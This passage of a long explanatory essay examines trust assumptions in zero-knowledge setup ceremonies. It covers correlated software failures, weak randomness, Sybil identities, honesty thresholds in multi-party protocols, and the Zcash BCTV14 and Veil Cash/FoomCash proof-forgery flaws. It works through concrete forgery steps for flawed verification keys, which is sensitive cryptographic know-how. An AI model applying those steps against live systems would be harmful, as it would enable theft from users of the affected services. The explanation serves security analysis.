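A legal order is a danger only if it reaches participants before they have erased their secrets. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing participants with different backgrounds and interests, in different parts of the world.

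They also found that many projects had not documented their ceremonies well enough for anyone to write a second client, so participants had to download and run the organisers' code. Separate ceremonies can also depend on the same code. For example, PSE used one toolkit, p0tion, for both its own projects and outside ones.

An audit can lower c, but it may leave out the software that the most participants share. SECBIT Labs' *KZG10 Ceremony Audit Report* (2022) excluded the security of the underlying libraries and of the coordinator's software. Sigma Prime later found a mistake in a function that generated contributors' secrets. The function produced 64 random bytes, so that every secret would be almost equally likely, but used only 32 of them. Sigma Prime rated the mistake low severity, and the developers fixed it. A worse mistake in the same function could have weakened the secrets of everyone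 who used it.

Participants also share the coordinator. Sigma Prime found a zero-secret flaw in Ethereum's sequencer that could have wiped out all earlier contributions, however honest. Participants can also fail together by leaving verification to someone else. Baghery describes attacks that become possible when participants and users do this.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

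Knight and Leveson tested this assumption for N-version programming, in which several people each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. In theory, this is very reliable, because independent versions would rarely be wrong at the same time.

The experiment used 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and 18 by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program, which had already gone through several million tests.

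Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They actually did so in 1,255 cases, ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. If failures had been independent, the chance of even one such case would have been less than one in a trillion, given the programs' individual failure rates.

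Programs written at different universities did not fail independently. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed in all of those cases. If the two had failed independently, we would expect less than one joint failure.

The programmers had often made the same mistakes, and about half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that testing may catch unusual mistakes more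 easily and leave the common ones behind.

These results are less worrying for ceremonies than for voting systems. If two out of three programs make the same mistake, they outvote the third, but a ceremony fails only if every participant fails. Even in the two worst cases, 19 of the 27 programs were right, so a system that needed only one correct program would have passed all million tests. Knight and Leveson conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independent model predicts, but they don't reject it.

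Knight and Leveson also acknowledge that they tested only one problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the method has revived because language models can now write the extra versions cheaply.

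A more recent case involves zero-knowledge proof systems, many of which use the Fiat–Shamir transformation to replace a verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function. Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) lists seven code libraries, from seven organisations, that had implemented the transformation insecurely, which allowed people to forge proofs. One of the organisations was SECBIT Labs, which audited Ethereum's ceremony software that year.

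It is much harder to show by experiment that programs fail independently than to show that they don't. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that testing can't justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. There is even less evidence for ceremonies, because only a few dozen have been held and a leaked secret may never be discovered. A claim that c is one in a million is therefore a judgement rather than a measurement.

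### When computers choose predictable secrets

In 2006, developers of Debian, a version of Linux, removed code from their copy of the cryptographic library OpenSSL because testing tools had produced warnings about it. Schneier on Security's *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* explains that this code had mixed random data into the starting state of the random number generator. Without it, the starting state depended only on the process ID, a number that Linux gives each running program. According to Debian, this left 32,767 possible streams of "random" numbers for each of three types of processor, or 98,301 in total. The project announced the flaw in May 2008, about 20 months after the first weak keys.

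This flaw would have ruined a ceremony of any size if everyone had used the same program with that generator. Each contributor's secret would have been one of at most 98,301 numbers. An attacker could have made a single list of the public keys for these numbers, looked up every contributor's published key in it, and multiplied the matching secrets together to get tau.

On the other hand, a large ceremony would have made the flaw easier to notice. In Ethereum's protocol, two contributors with the same secret have the same public key. If all 98,301 secrets were equally likely, a repeat would become more likely than not after about 370 contributions. But looking for repeated keys wouldn't expose a sabotaged generator whose numbers look random to everyone except its designer.

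The encryption program GnuPG was unaffected even on the same computers, so a participant whose client used GnuPG's random number generator could have protected everyone else.

Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) found in *Mining Your Ps and Qs* that weak randomness was a much wider problem. They scanned the public internet for servers using TLS and SSH, two common security protocols, and computed the private keys of 64,000 TLS servers (0.50%) and 108,000 SSH servers (1.06%).

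One of their methods works on RSA keys, each of which contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Suppose two devices publish the products 77 and 91. At realistic sizes, nobody can factor either number directly. But a computer can quickly find their largest common divisor, 7, and dividing by it gives the other factors, 11 and 13. Devices can share a prime if their generators start in the same state. Heninger and colleagues checked 11 million such products against one another in less than two hours.

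Nearly all the weak keys came from devices such as routers and firewalls, which typically generate their keys when someone first switches them on. They may not have collected enough unpredictable data by then, so the random number generator in Linux could give predictable output. The researchers identified vulnerable products from 55 manufacturers. Devices with related keys almost always shared a manufacturer or model.

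An average failure rate can mislead because failures cluster in this way. If 1% of devices fail, six devices that fail independently will all fail one time in a trillion. But six routers of the same faulty model may well all fail.

Most people contribute to ceremonies from ordinary personal computers, and Heninger and colleagues saw no reason to doubt most keys generated on those. To guard against spying, a participant can use a new machine that starts from a disc and has no hard drive or network connection, but such a machine, like a router, has fewer sources of unpredictable data. The extra randomness that Sprout's participants typed in was therefore a sensible addition.

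Linux developers fixed the flaw in its generator, but many weak devices stayed in use. Hastings, Fried and Heninger tracked how manufacturers and owners responded in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (2016). Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* reports that the number of RSA keys with a shared prime, in random samples of 10 million, fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to just over 1,200 in 2021. Owners of these devices can update the software and generate new keys, but people who use a fixed reference string can't replace a weak secret that went into it.

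### Why fake participants do less harm here than in a vote

The formula assumes that n counts separate people, but one person can take part under many names. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that strangers on a network can't reliably prove that they are separate unless an authority vouches for them. The only direct test is a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at once. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten people. If the tests are run one after another, the attacker can pass as any number of people.

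An attacker with 101 of these Sybil identities can outvote 100 honest people. In a ceremony, the same identities only add 101 secrets that he already knows. He still lacks the honest participants' secrets, so he is no closer to learning tau.

Sybil identities can do harm if they keep honest people out. Ng and colleagues therefore require that nobody can prevent anyone else from contributing. If a ceremony has ten places and draws names at random from a large queue in which 90% of the names are false, there is a 35% chance that no honest person gets in. With 100 places, the chance falls to about 1 in 38,000, so a long ceremony is hard to take over in this way. Sign-in rules make false names harder to create, but they can also exclude honest newcomers.

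The other danger is that observers count false names as evidence of honesty. L2BEAT's *The trusted setups framework for ZK Catalog* proposes rating the setups behind applications on layer-2 networks. A setup needs at least 30 contributions for the middle rating, a number L2BEAT calls somewhat arbitrary, and 150 for the top one. It must also have been open to the public, with published client code, contributions and participant identifiers. These conditions make it harder for organisers to invent every participant, but L2BEAT accepts email addresses as identifiers, and one person can easily have several. A setup with 150 contributors who all used the same web page could earn the top rating, while one with ten rival experts running ten different programs would get the lowest.

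### How to judge a ceremony by its groups

An observer can instead ask how many separate things would have to go wrong for everyone to fail. This takes three steps:

1. Treat contributors as one person if there is no good evidence that they are separate.
2. Note what each remaining contributor used and whom they worked for, including the client, its libraries, the operating system, the hardware, the employer and the country.
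3. Look for the smallest set of failures that would affect every contributor.

If one failure is enough to compromise every participant, the whole ceremony is a single group for that failure. All six Sprout participants ran the same disc, so they were one group for software, even though they did not all have the same employer. The first Powers of Tau ceremony had at least two software groups, because several people used Valsorda's version of the program.

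The earlier formula shows how much a second group is worth. Suppose each contributor again has a 10% chance of failing alone, and each of two programs has a separate 1% chance of a flaw that spoils every contribution made with it:

| Contributors | Programs | Chance that everyone fails |
|---|---|---|
| 141,416 | All use program A | 1% |
| 101 | 100 use A and one uses B | 0.11% |
| 4 | Two use A and two use B | 0.04% |
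| 12 | Six use A and six use B | 0.01% |

On these assumptions, four people using two programs are about 25 times safer than 141,416 people using one. But both programs may get their random numbers from the same operating system. If its generator has a 0.1% chance of being broken, the risk can't fall below 0.1%. Knight and Leveson's results also suggest that two programs may contain the same mistake even if their programmers never spoke to each other. An observer has to judge phase 1 and phase 2 separately.

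Counting groups takes more judgement than counting contributions, and it depends on what contributors say about themselves. Two correct programs turn the same secret into the same string, so the transcript can't show which program a contributor used. An invented group makes the ceremony look safer than it is, though it doesn't damage the string.

The number of contributions still matters indirectly, because a large open ceremony is more likely to attract an unusual contributor. If one contributor in 10,000 wrote their own software, a ceremony with 141,416 contributions would have about 14 such people. The Ethereum Foundation relied less on chance by setting aside time for special contributions.

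## How much honesty do other cryptographic protocols need?

A ceremony succeeds even if an attacker controls all but one of its contributors. Other protocols that divide a task among several parties can fail when half or even a third of the parties are dishonest, depending on what the protocol guarantees.

Ceremonies belong to a wider field called secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from private inputs without showing one another the inputs. In 2017, the Boston Women's Workforce Council used it to compile pay statistics on 166,705 employees at 114 companies, which would not hand over their raw data. A completely trustworthy outsider could do the same job by collecting everyone's input and announcing the result. A protocol that replaces the outsider can have four separate goals:

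- Privacy: nobody learns more than the result and what follows from it.
- Correctness: the result is right.
- Fairness: dishonest parties get the result only if the honest ones get it too.
- Guaranteed output: the honest parties get the result whatever the others do.

Guaranteed output is a stronger property than fairness, because a fair protocol may still end with nobody receiving an output. Fairness matters most in tasks like signing a contract, where someone who receives the other side's signature first could stop without sending their own.

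### Parties who spy and parties who cheat

*How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) distinguishes two kinds of dishonest party. A passive one follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, like an election official who counts the votes correctly but also tries to find out who voted for whom. A malicious one may do anything, including sending false messages or none. Dishonest parties of either kind can secretly pool what they know.

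Many protocols rely on Shamir's secret sharing. To share the secret 4 among three people, a dealer picks a random line that has the value 4 at X = 0, say 3X + 4, and hands out its values at 1, 2 and 3. Modulo 11, these shares are 7, 10 and 2. Any two people can work out the line and read off the secret. One person alone learns nothing, because each possible secret fits exactly one line through their point. To withstand t colluders, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree t, which takes t + 1 shares to determine.

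People who hold shares of two secrets can add the secrets without talking to each other, since the sums of their shares are shares of the sum. Multiplication is harder because it raises the degree of the polynomial from t to 2t, just as multiplying two lines gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine. The group therefore needs at least 2t + 1 members, so fewer than half can be spies. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson (1988), in *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation*, showed how to bring the degree back down without revealing anything. A group with fewer than half spies can therefore compute any function privately, even if the spies have unlimited computing power.

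They also showed that no protocol of this type can tolerate more spies. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a bit and want to know whether at least one of the bits is a 1. If Alice holds a 1, she already knows the answer, so she must not be able to learn Bob's bit from the messages. The same applies to Bob. Together, these conditions mean that the messages must look alike for all four combinations of bits, including two 0s, where the answer is different. Cryptography avoids this problem because the messages can contain information that nobody has the computing power to extract. Goldreich and his co-authors used this to protect privacy against any number of passive parties.

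### Why some protocols need two thirds

Malicious parties can lie about their shares. If the third person in the example claims to hold 5 instead of 2, each pair of shares gives a different line, so the secret could be 4, 8 or 9 and nobody can tell who lied. Adding a fourth person, whose share is 5, shows which share is false, because three of the four shares fit the line 3X + 4 and no other line passes through more than two. In the same way, a group of 3t + 1 people can correct t false shares. Ben-Or and colleagues proved that fewer than a third of the parties may be malicious if the protocol must never go wrong and can't rely on cryptography.

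Three people may be unable to agree on what one of them said. Suppose Alice tells Bob "yes", and Carol tells Bob that Alice told her "no". Either Alice told Bob and Carol different things or Carol is lying, and Bob can't find out which. This is the problem of Byzantine agreement, and no deterministic protocol solves it when a third or more of the parties are faulty. For three parties with one faulty, Graham and Yao, in *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements*, give the best achievable probability of agreement as (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%.

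A broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone, removes the disagreement about what Alice said but doesn't expose false shares. Rabin and Ben-Or solved that problem in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (1989) by accepting a tiny chance of error, which raised the limit from a third to a half.

Their main tool is a check that works without cryptographic assumptions. Suppose a dealer gives Alice the value 4, which she will later pass on to Bob, and a random number, 3. The dealer gives Bob a random number, 2, and the total 4 + 2 · 3 = 10, calculated modulo 11. When Alice hands over her two numbers, Bob recalculates the total. If she wants him to accept 5 instead of 4, she has to replace her 3 with 8, since 5 + 2 · 8 is also 10 modulo 11. She doesn't know Bob's 2, so she has to guess, and her chance of success is one in ten. With a large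 modulus, that chance is negligible. Until Alice hands over her numbers, Bob can't learn anything about the 4 from his own.

Members of an honest majority must keep their shares secret as well as follow the protocol. In a group of 101 that guards against 50 colluders, any 51 members who pool their shares can recover everyone's inputs, whatever their reasons. Reconstructing the secret from a setup ceremony with 101 contributors would require all 101 to pool theirs.

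### What it costs to tolerate all but one

A protocol can withstand n − 1 colluders by making every share necessary. *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) describes a protocol, known as SPDZ, that does this. Three people might hold the secret 4 as the shares 9, 2 and 4, which add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11. If the first two collude, they still need the third share, and every secret from 0 to 10 remains possible. An honest contributor's factor hides tau in the same way.

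To catch cheats, the parties also hold shares of a tag, which is the secret multiplied by a key that nobody knows yet. If the secret is 4 and the key is 3, the tag is 12, or 1 modulo 11. A cheat who adds 2 to his share changes the secret to 6, and to match it he has to add 2 · 3 = 6 to the tag, a number he can only guess. The parties reveal the key at the end, after they have committed to their parts of the check, so a cheat learns it too late to use it.

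SPDZ is fast enough to be practical. With three computers, multiplying two 64-bit numbers took 0.05 milliseconds, after about 13 milliseconds of preparation. But if one party stops responding, nobody can replace the missing share, and the computation ends without a result. The computation also ends if a check fails, and the protocol doesn't identify who cheated.

Goldreich and his co-authors had faced the same choice. Their 1987 paper tolerates malicious parties only if they are a minority. A later summary of the work, *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, adds a version for a dishonest majority. Dishonest parties can halt this version, but the others will detect them.

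Protocols based on shares can't avoid this tradeoff. Suppose ten parties share their secrets so that they can carry on if any two fall silent. The other eight must then hold enough shares to recover every secret, so eight colluders could recover them too. A group that wants to withstand nine colluders can't carry on if anyone falls silent. If the number who might collude equals the number who might fall silent, that number must be less than half the group.

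### Why nobody can toss a fair coin with a likely cheat

A party who can stop a protocol may also be able to influence its result. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin by telephone. Alice picks a random bit and sends Bob a commitment to it, Bob answers with a random bit, and Alice reveals hers. The result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. Neither of them can choose a bit to suit the other's, but Alice sees the result first. If she wants a 0 and sees a 1, she can hang up. If Bob then tosses a coin by himself, Alice gets her 0 three times out of four. He could instead treat every broken call as a 1, but then if Alice secretly wanted a 1, she could always get it by hanging up when she saw a 0.

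In *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, Cleve (1986) proved that no protocol can remove this advantage. The proof compares what each party would output by default if the other quit at a given moment. Before the first message, the two defaults are independent, so if they are fair, they match half the time. At the end of the protocol, they should always match. The messages must therefore raise the rate of agreement from 50% to 100%, and at some of them it has to jump. Just before such a jump, one party's default already gives information about the final result that the other's does not. That party can check its own default, then continue if it likes the result and quit if it doesn't.

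Cleve listed the cheating strategies of this kind for a protocol with r rounds. In each round, either party can aim for a 0 or a 1, which makes 4r strategies, and quitting at the start adds one more. If honest parties always agree, the average bias of these strategies is at least ½ divided by 4r + 1, so at least one strategy achieves that much bias. With ten rounds, a cheat can shift the probability of an outcome by at least 1.2 percentage points. Adding rounds lowers the bound, but reducing it to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a typical cryptographic standard, would take about 2⁹⁷ rounds.

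The cheater only has to run the honest program and sometimes stop early, so stronger cryptography doesn't help. Cleve extends the theorem to larger groups by dividing the parties into two halves and treating each half as a single party, so if all the members of one half collude, they can bias the coin. An honest majority can prevent this because it can finish the protocol without the parties that quit.

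Without an honest majority, a group can at best limit the damage. Cleve described a two-party protocol that tosses many coins and takes the majority result, so someone who quits can spoil only one toss. Its bias varies inversely with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make the bias ten times smaller. According to *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, by Beimel, Omri and Orlov, nobody improved on that rate for more than two decades. The problem extends beyond coin tossing. Cohen and Lindell (2016) state in *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* that without an honest majority, neither fairness nor guaranteed output is always possible.

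### How ceremonies avoid most of the cost

If one participant had dropped out of the Sprout ceremony, the others would have had to start again. Later ceremonies can skip anyone who stops responding, because no earlier step relied on that person's secret.

The last contributor still has Alice's advantage, since they see the new string before anyone else. Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that this bias doesn't help anyone forge proofs, so ceremonies can tolerate it even without a random beacon. But if a project used the string's last digit to award a prize, the last contributor could keep generating new strings until a friend won.

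Ceremonies also require less of their honest participants over time. An honest contributor should destroy their secret and can leave as soon as their turn is over, whereas honest parties in most multi-party computations must keep their shares safe and available until the end. However, honest contributors can't stop a coordinator from shutting the ceremony down.

### One party keeps a secret

Vitalik Buterin's 2020 essay on trust models, republished on HackerNoon as *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, classifies systems by how many people out of the total must behave as expected. A company's server is "1 of 1", and a blockchain that needs an honest majority is "N/2 of N". Buterin puts trusted setups in the class "1 of N", together with systems in which anyone can prove fraud. He considers this class much closer to needing no trust than to needing a majority.

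One reason he gives is that if the party you deal with turns bad, you can switch to another. This is true of many services but not of a finished ceremony, whose users can't replace the contributors. The label also covers different tasks. A ceremony needs one person who keeps a secret, while a fraud-proof system needs one who reports an error.

Anonymous messaging is closer to a ceremony. In 1981, David Chaum proposed sending messages through servers called mixes. A mix collects a batch of encrypted messages, removes a layer of encryption from each and sends them on in a different order. *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* explains that any single mix in a chain can hide who sent what, even if all the others reveal how they reordered their messages. A mix that drops a message is easier to catch than one that leaks, because the sender can ask for signed receipts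 and use them to show which mix failed.

Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues named this assumption "anytrust" in *Scalable Anonymous Group Communication in the Anytrust Model* (2012). Users of their system must trust that at least one server follows the protocol and doesn't save or leak what it should hide, but they don't need to know which one. In Tor, a widely used anonymity network, a message typically passes through three relays, and an attacker who controls the first and last can identify the sender. If each machine independently had a 20% chance of being bad, the first and last relays would both be bad 4% of the time, while ten anytrust servers would all be bad about once in ten million times. The anytrust system also relies on a leader to keep it running. A bad leader can make the system unusable but can't expose anyone.

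### One party speaks up

An optimistic rollup is a layer-2 network whose operator posts results on Ethereum without proving them. The results become final after a waiting period unless somebody challenges them. In *BoLD*, the dispute system of the Arbitrum rollup, the period is 6.4 days. The two sides of a dispute narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which Ethereum then carries out itself. If each exchange halves the disputed part, 40 exchanges reduce a trillion steps to one. Dishonest participants can't outvote an honest challenger, however many there are, because Ethereum decides the dispute by checking that step. A referee can settle disputes about machine-learning work in a similar way.

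Besides telling the truth, the honest challenger must keep recomputing the results and objecting in time as long as the network runs, which takes money and computing power. Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* adds the condition that the honest party still has resources, which an attacker with many false identities may try to exhaust. Cartesi's *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man* therefore defines "one honest validator" as a unit of honest resources, such as capital and computation, rather than a person.

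Someone must also be willing to search for fraud. Buterin calls this slightly altruistic by default, since a challenger who never finds any fraud earns nothing, though he thinks designers can change the incentives. Until BoLD opened the role to anyone, Arbitrum accepted challenges only from an approved list, partly because a malicious validator could otherwise have delayed withdrawals repeatedly, according to The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation*.

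A majority of Ethereum's validators could defeat even a well-funded challenger by blocking the challenge until the waiting period ended. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* discusses how long the period must be to withstand this. The usual answer was seven days. As L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* explains, the community would need about six days to detect the attack and move to a version of the blockchain without the attackers, which leaves one day for the challenge. The same post proposes a minimum of five days for some networks. With either period, a lone challenger depends on Ethereum's users to defeat a dishonest majority of validators.

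### One party votes

Some disputes can't be settled by evidence from a single honest party. If two valid payments spend the same coin, no calculation can show which came first. A blockchain's validators have to decide by majority vote, so one honest validator in a thousand will be outvoted.

Many rollups also have a security council that can override the normal rules, for example to repair a bug. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* describes standards under which major changes need the approval of at least 75% of the council, and at least 26% of its members must be independent of the core team. In a council of twelve, nine members can approve a change, so it takes four honest members to block one. The network needs one honest challenger to catch false results, but more than a quarter of its council must be honest to block a harmful override.

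These requirements differ in timing and visibility as well as in number:

| Protocol | Honest parties needed | What they must do | When they must act | Is failure visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup ceremony | One in each phase | Choose a random secret, leak it to nobody and erase it | Once, before the string is final | A leak is not |
| Mixes or anytrust servers | One | Reorder messages and keep the order secret | For every batch | A leak is not, but a lost message can be |
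| SPDZ | One for privacy and correctness, all for a result | Keep their shares secret and check the tags | Until the computation ends | A halt is, but pooled shares are not |
| Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol | More than half | Follow the rules and keep their shares secret | Until the computation ends | Pooled shares are not |
| Ben-Or and colleagues' protocol with malicious parties | More than two thirds | Follow the rules and keep their shares secret | Until the computation ends | Pooled shares are not |
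| Fair coin toss | More than half | Finish the toss if others quit | In every round | Quitting is, but the reason may not be |
| Optimistic rollup | One with enough resources, if Ethereum accepts the challenge | Recompute results and challenge false ones | Within about a week of every result | Yes, to anyone who recomputes the result |
| Security council (75% rule) | More than a quarter | Vote against a harmful change | At every vote | Yes, if the votes are public |

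Users can learn more from a system's track record when its failures are visible. If a rollup has run for years and many people have recomputed its results without finding a false one, that is good evidence that the system works. An equally long clean record is weaker evidence that a ceremony was secure, because someone who obtained its secret could have forged proofs without being detected.

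## What can break a setup that no participant betrayed?

Even if all six participants in the 2016 Zcash ceremony erased their secrets, a stranger could have forged coins until October 2018, because the design of the proof system had put values into the public record that made forgery possible without those secrets. In February 2026, people emptied two smaller services, Veil Cash and FoomCash. Their setups had no contributions to phase 2, so there was no participant whose honesty could have protected them.

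### An error in the 2014 proof system

Ariel Gabizon worked for the Zcash company and had helped write the paper on Sprout's ceremony. On 1 March 2018, while preparing a conference talk in Curaçao, he noticed a small mathematical mistake in a paper on which Zcash and several other currencies relied, according to Hackett (2019) in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*. The paper described BCTV14, a version of the Pinocchio proof system named after its authors (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza) and its year.

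BCTV14's reference string contained elements that the original Pinocchio had left out. Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, explains that these elements let anyone turn a valid proof for one public input (the part of a statement that everyone can see) into a proof for any other. In Zcash, a forger could have turned a proof for an ordinary payment into a proof for a payment that created coins.

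*The infinite inflation glitch*, a post on a cryptography forum, works through the attack. A BCTV14 verifier computes one value from the public input, and the prover supplies another that depends on private data. The main checks use only the sum of the two. A cheating prover therefore tries to change the public input and adjust the supplied value so that the sum stays the same.

To prevent this, the verifier also requires a partner for the prover's value, whose exponent is the original exponent multiplied by a secret number, alpha. The string should contain partners only for the entries for private data, so a prover can't mix public entries into their own value. BCTV14 published partners for the public entries too.

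In the small group used earlier (powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11), suppose the public entry has the exponent 3 and alpha is 5. The surplus partner then has the exponent 15, which is 4 modulo 11. A forger has a valid proof for the input 1 and wants one for the input 4:

| Exponent | Valid proof for input 1 | Forged proof for input 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's value (input times 3) | 3 | 12, or 1 |
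| Prover's value | 7 | 7 − 3 · 3 = −2, or 9 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 |
| Partner (prover's value times 5) | 35, or 2 | 2 − 3 · 4 = −10, or 1 |

The forged partner is correct, since 9 · 5 = 45, which is 1 modulo 11. The forger never sees these exponents and works only with published elements. Dividing the old value, 13, by the cube of the public entry, 8³, gives 6. Dividing the old partner, 4, by the cube of the surplus element, 16³, gives 2. Without the surplus element, the forger could compute the 6 but not its partner.

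An honest prover or verifier never uses the surplus elements, and some programs based on BCTV14 left them out. Those programs were safe, though their developers probably omitted the elements only to save space.

### How the transcript became dangerous

Sprout's participants computed the surplus elements because the design called for them, and the company published them in the transcript that let outsiders check the ceremony. Anyone with the transcript could therefore have made false proofs (Sophos, 2019) and used them to forge coins.

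Andrew Miller, who took the first turn in 2016, said after the disclosure that the risk would have been much higher if the organisers had spread the transcript more widely. He also pointed out that anyone who analysed the published protocol could have found the flaw.

*The infinite inflation glitch* blames the lack of a full, dedicated security proof for BCTV14, which gave people false confidence in it. An earlier warning came in 2015, when Parno's *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK* reported a different soundness flaw in a proof system of the same family. Wilcox and the four researchers who wrote BCTV14 responded to his report in *A Bug in libsnark* (2015), but the surplus elements went unnoticed for almost three more years.

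Gabizon's paper proves BCTV14 secure when the surplus elements are removed. The proof assumes that attackers can only combine group elements in the ordinary ways and requires the circuit's polynomials to meet a certain algebraic condition.

### The secret repair

Gabizon told Sean Bowe, and they brought in Zooko Wilcox and his brother Nathan, the company's chief technology officer. According to Hackett, the four kept the flaw secret for almost eight months. An emergency change to the network would have drawn attention to it, so they hid the repair in Sapling, an upgrade the company was already planning. Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018. It replaced BCTV14 with Groth's 2016 system and gave the old Sprout addresses new parameters from a larger ceremony.

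In the meantime, the company took the transcript offline and told people that someone had deleted it by accident. Even after the upgrade, a company developer wrote in the forum thread *Transcript from Sprout MPC Restored* that his only backup had been on a laptop he had since wiped. The company rebuilt the transcript from the participants' DVDs, including discs that Snowden uploaded under his false name. When the company disclosed the flaw on 5 February 2019, it admitted that the accidental deletion was a cover story.

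While the transcript was offline, outsiders couldn't check Zcash's parameters against the hashes the participants had posted, so they couldn't rule out that a hacker had replaced the parameters. The four presumably judged that a live forgery risk was worse, and that judgment is hard to fault. But people who asked for the transcript during those months got a false answer about the evidence for the setup.

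Other currencies had copied Sprout's parameters. On 13 November 2018, the company warned the two most valuable of these, Komodo and Horizen, and both fixed their systems before the disclosure. It did not warn Bitcoin Private, whose coins were worth $18 million in total and which was apparently still vulnerable on the day of the disclosure. Wilcox told Hackett that he had not wanted to tell more people until most of the money at risk was safe.

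### Did anyone use the flaw?

The company did not believe so, but conceded that it couldn't be certain. Its main reasons for doubting it were that very few people understood the cryptography well enough, few had downloaded the transcript, and the company had seen no unusual movements of coins.

These reasons make a forgery unlikely but don't come close to ruling one out. Gabizon found the mistake while preparing a talk, so another specialist could have found it in the four years after the paper appeared. A forger needed only one copy of the transcript. The lack of large transfers is evidence only against a forger who moved the money quickly. In 2026, zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* still listed the Zcash flaw among those that someone may or may not have exploited.

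### What the turnstile can show

The best public evidence comes from the turnstile, a measure of the money supply that Wilcox had proposed in 2016. Payments within a shielded pool hide their amounts, but payments into or out of the pool show theirs, so anyone can subtract the total that has left from the total that has entered. Electric Coin Company's *Defense Against Counterfeiting in Shielded Pools* states that if the result is negative, counterfeiting has taken place.

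The company's original plan, if that happened, was to investigate and perhaps close the pool, which would have destroyed honest users' coins along with the forged ones. In 2019, it proposed *Turnstile Enforcement Against Counterfeiting*, under which every node automatically rejects any block that would make a pool's total negative. Another rule limits how many new coins each block can create, so even a broken shielded pool can't increase the total supply outside it.

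Suppose honest users have put 100 coins into a pool, and a forger creates another 30 inside it. The forger withdraws 30 coins, and the public total falls to 70. This looks normal, because honest users withdraw coins too. But the honest users still think they own 100 coins. If they all try to withdraw, the network blocks the last 30. The turnstile protects everyone outside the pool, but the users who withdraw last bear the loss.

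A negative total would prove counterfeiting, but a positive one would not rule it out. Forged coins may still be in the pool, or the forger may have withdrawn them while honest users left theirs in. A flaw in Orchard, a later pool, left Zcash's developers with the same uncertainty in 2026.

Evidence about whether coins were forged improves as a pool empties. Sprout has accepted no deposits since November 2020, and *Security Disclosure* (Wilcox, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) puts its balance at about 25,424 coins in March 2026. If a forger had withdrawn coins earlier, the remaining owners would have claims to more than the balance, and some would eventually be unable to withdraw. However, owners who have lost their keys will never try to withdraw, so a forgery could go undetected forever.

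### A setup with no phase 2

Veil Cash ran on Base, a layer-2 network. Users deposited 0.1 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and later withdrew it by proving in zero knowledge that they had made a deposit, without revealing which one. FoomCash was a private lottery on Base and Ethereum, and players collected their money in a similar way. Both projects used Groth's system and a popular toolkit called snarkjs.

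In exponents, the verifier in Groth's system checks that

A · B = alpha · beta + x · gamma + C · delta

A, B and C come from the proof, and x comes from the public input. The setup fixes alpha, beta, gamma and delta, and the verification key publishes a group element for each of them. When a developer starts phase 2, snarkjs gives gamma and delta the same placeholder value, 1. Each contribution then multiplies delta by a random secret and leaves gamma unchanged. The developers of Veil Cash and FoomCash produced their finished keys without any contributions, so delta kept its placeholder value.

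A forger copies the elements for alpha and beta from the key and uses them as A and B. For C, the forger uses −x, which anyone can compute in the exponent from the public input. Because gamma equals delta, the last two terms cancel:

alpha · beta + x · gamma − x · gamma = alpha · beta

The check passes for every public input, whether or not the statement is true. zkSecurity demonstrated this with a small circuit meant to prove knowledge of two factors of a number. Its forged proof for 999 contained no factors, and the verifier accepted it.

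More generally, anyone who knows the ratio of gamma to delta can forge a proof by setting C to −x · gamma/delta. Phase 2 makes this ratio secret. One honest contribution would have protected both services. Even with a dishonest contribution, only the contributor and the people they told could have forged proofs.

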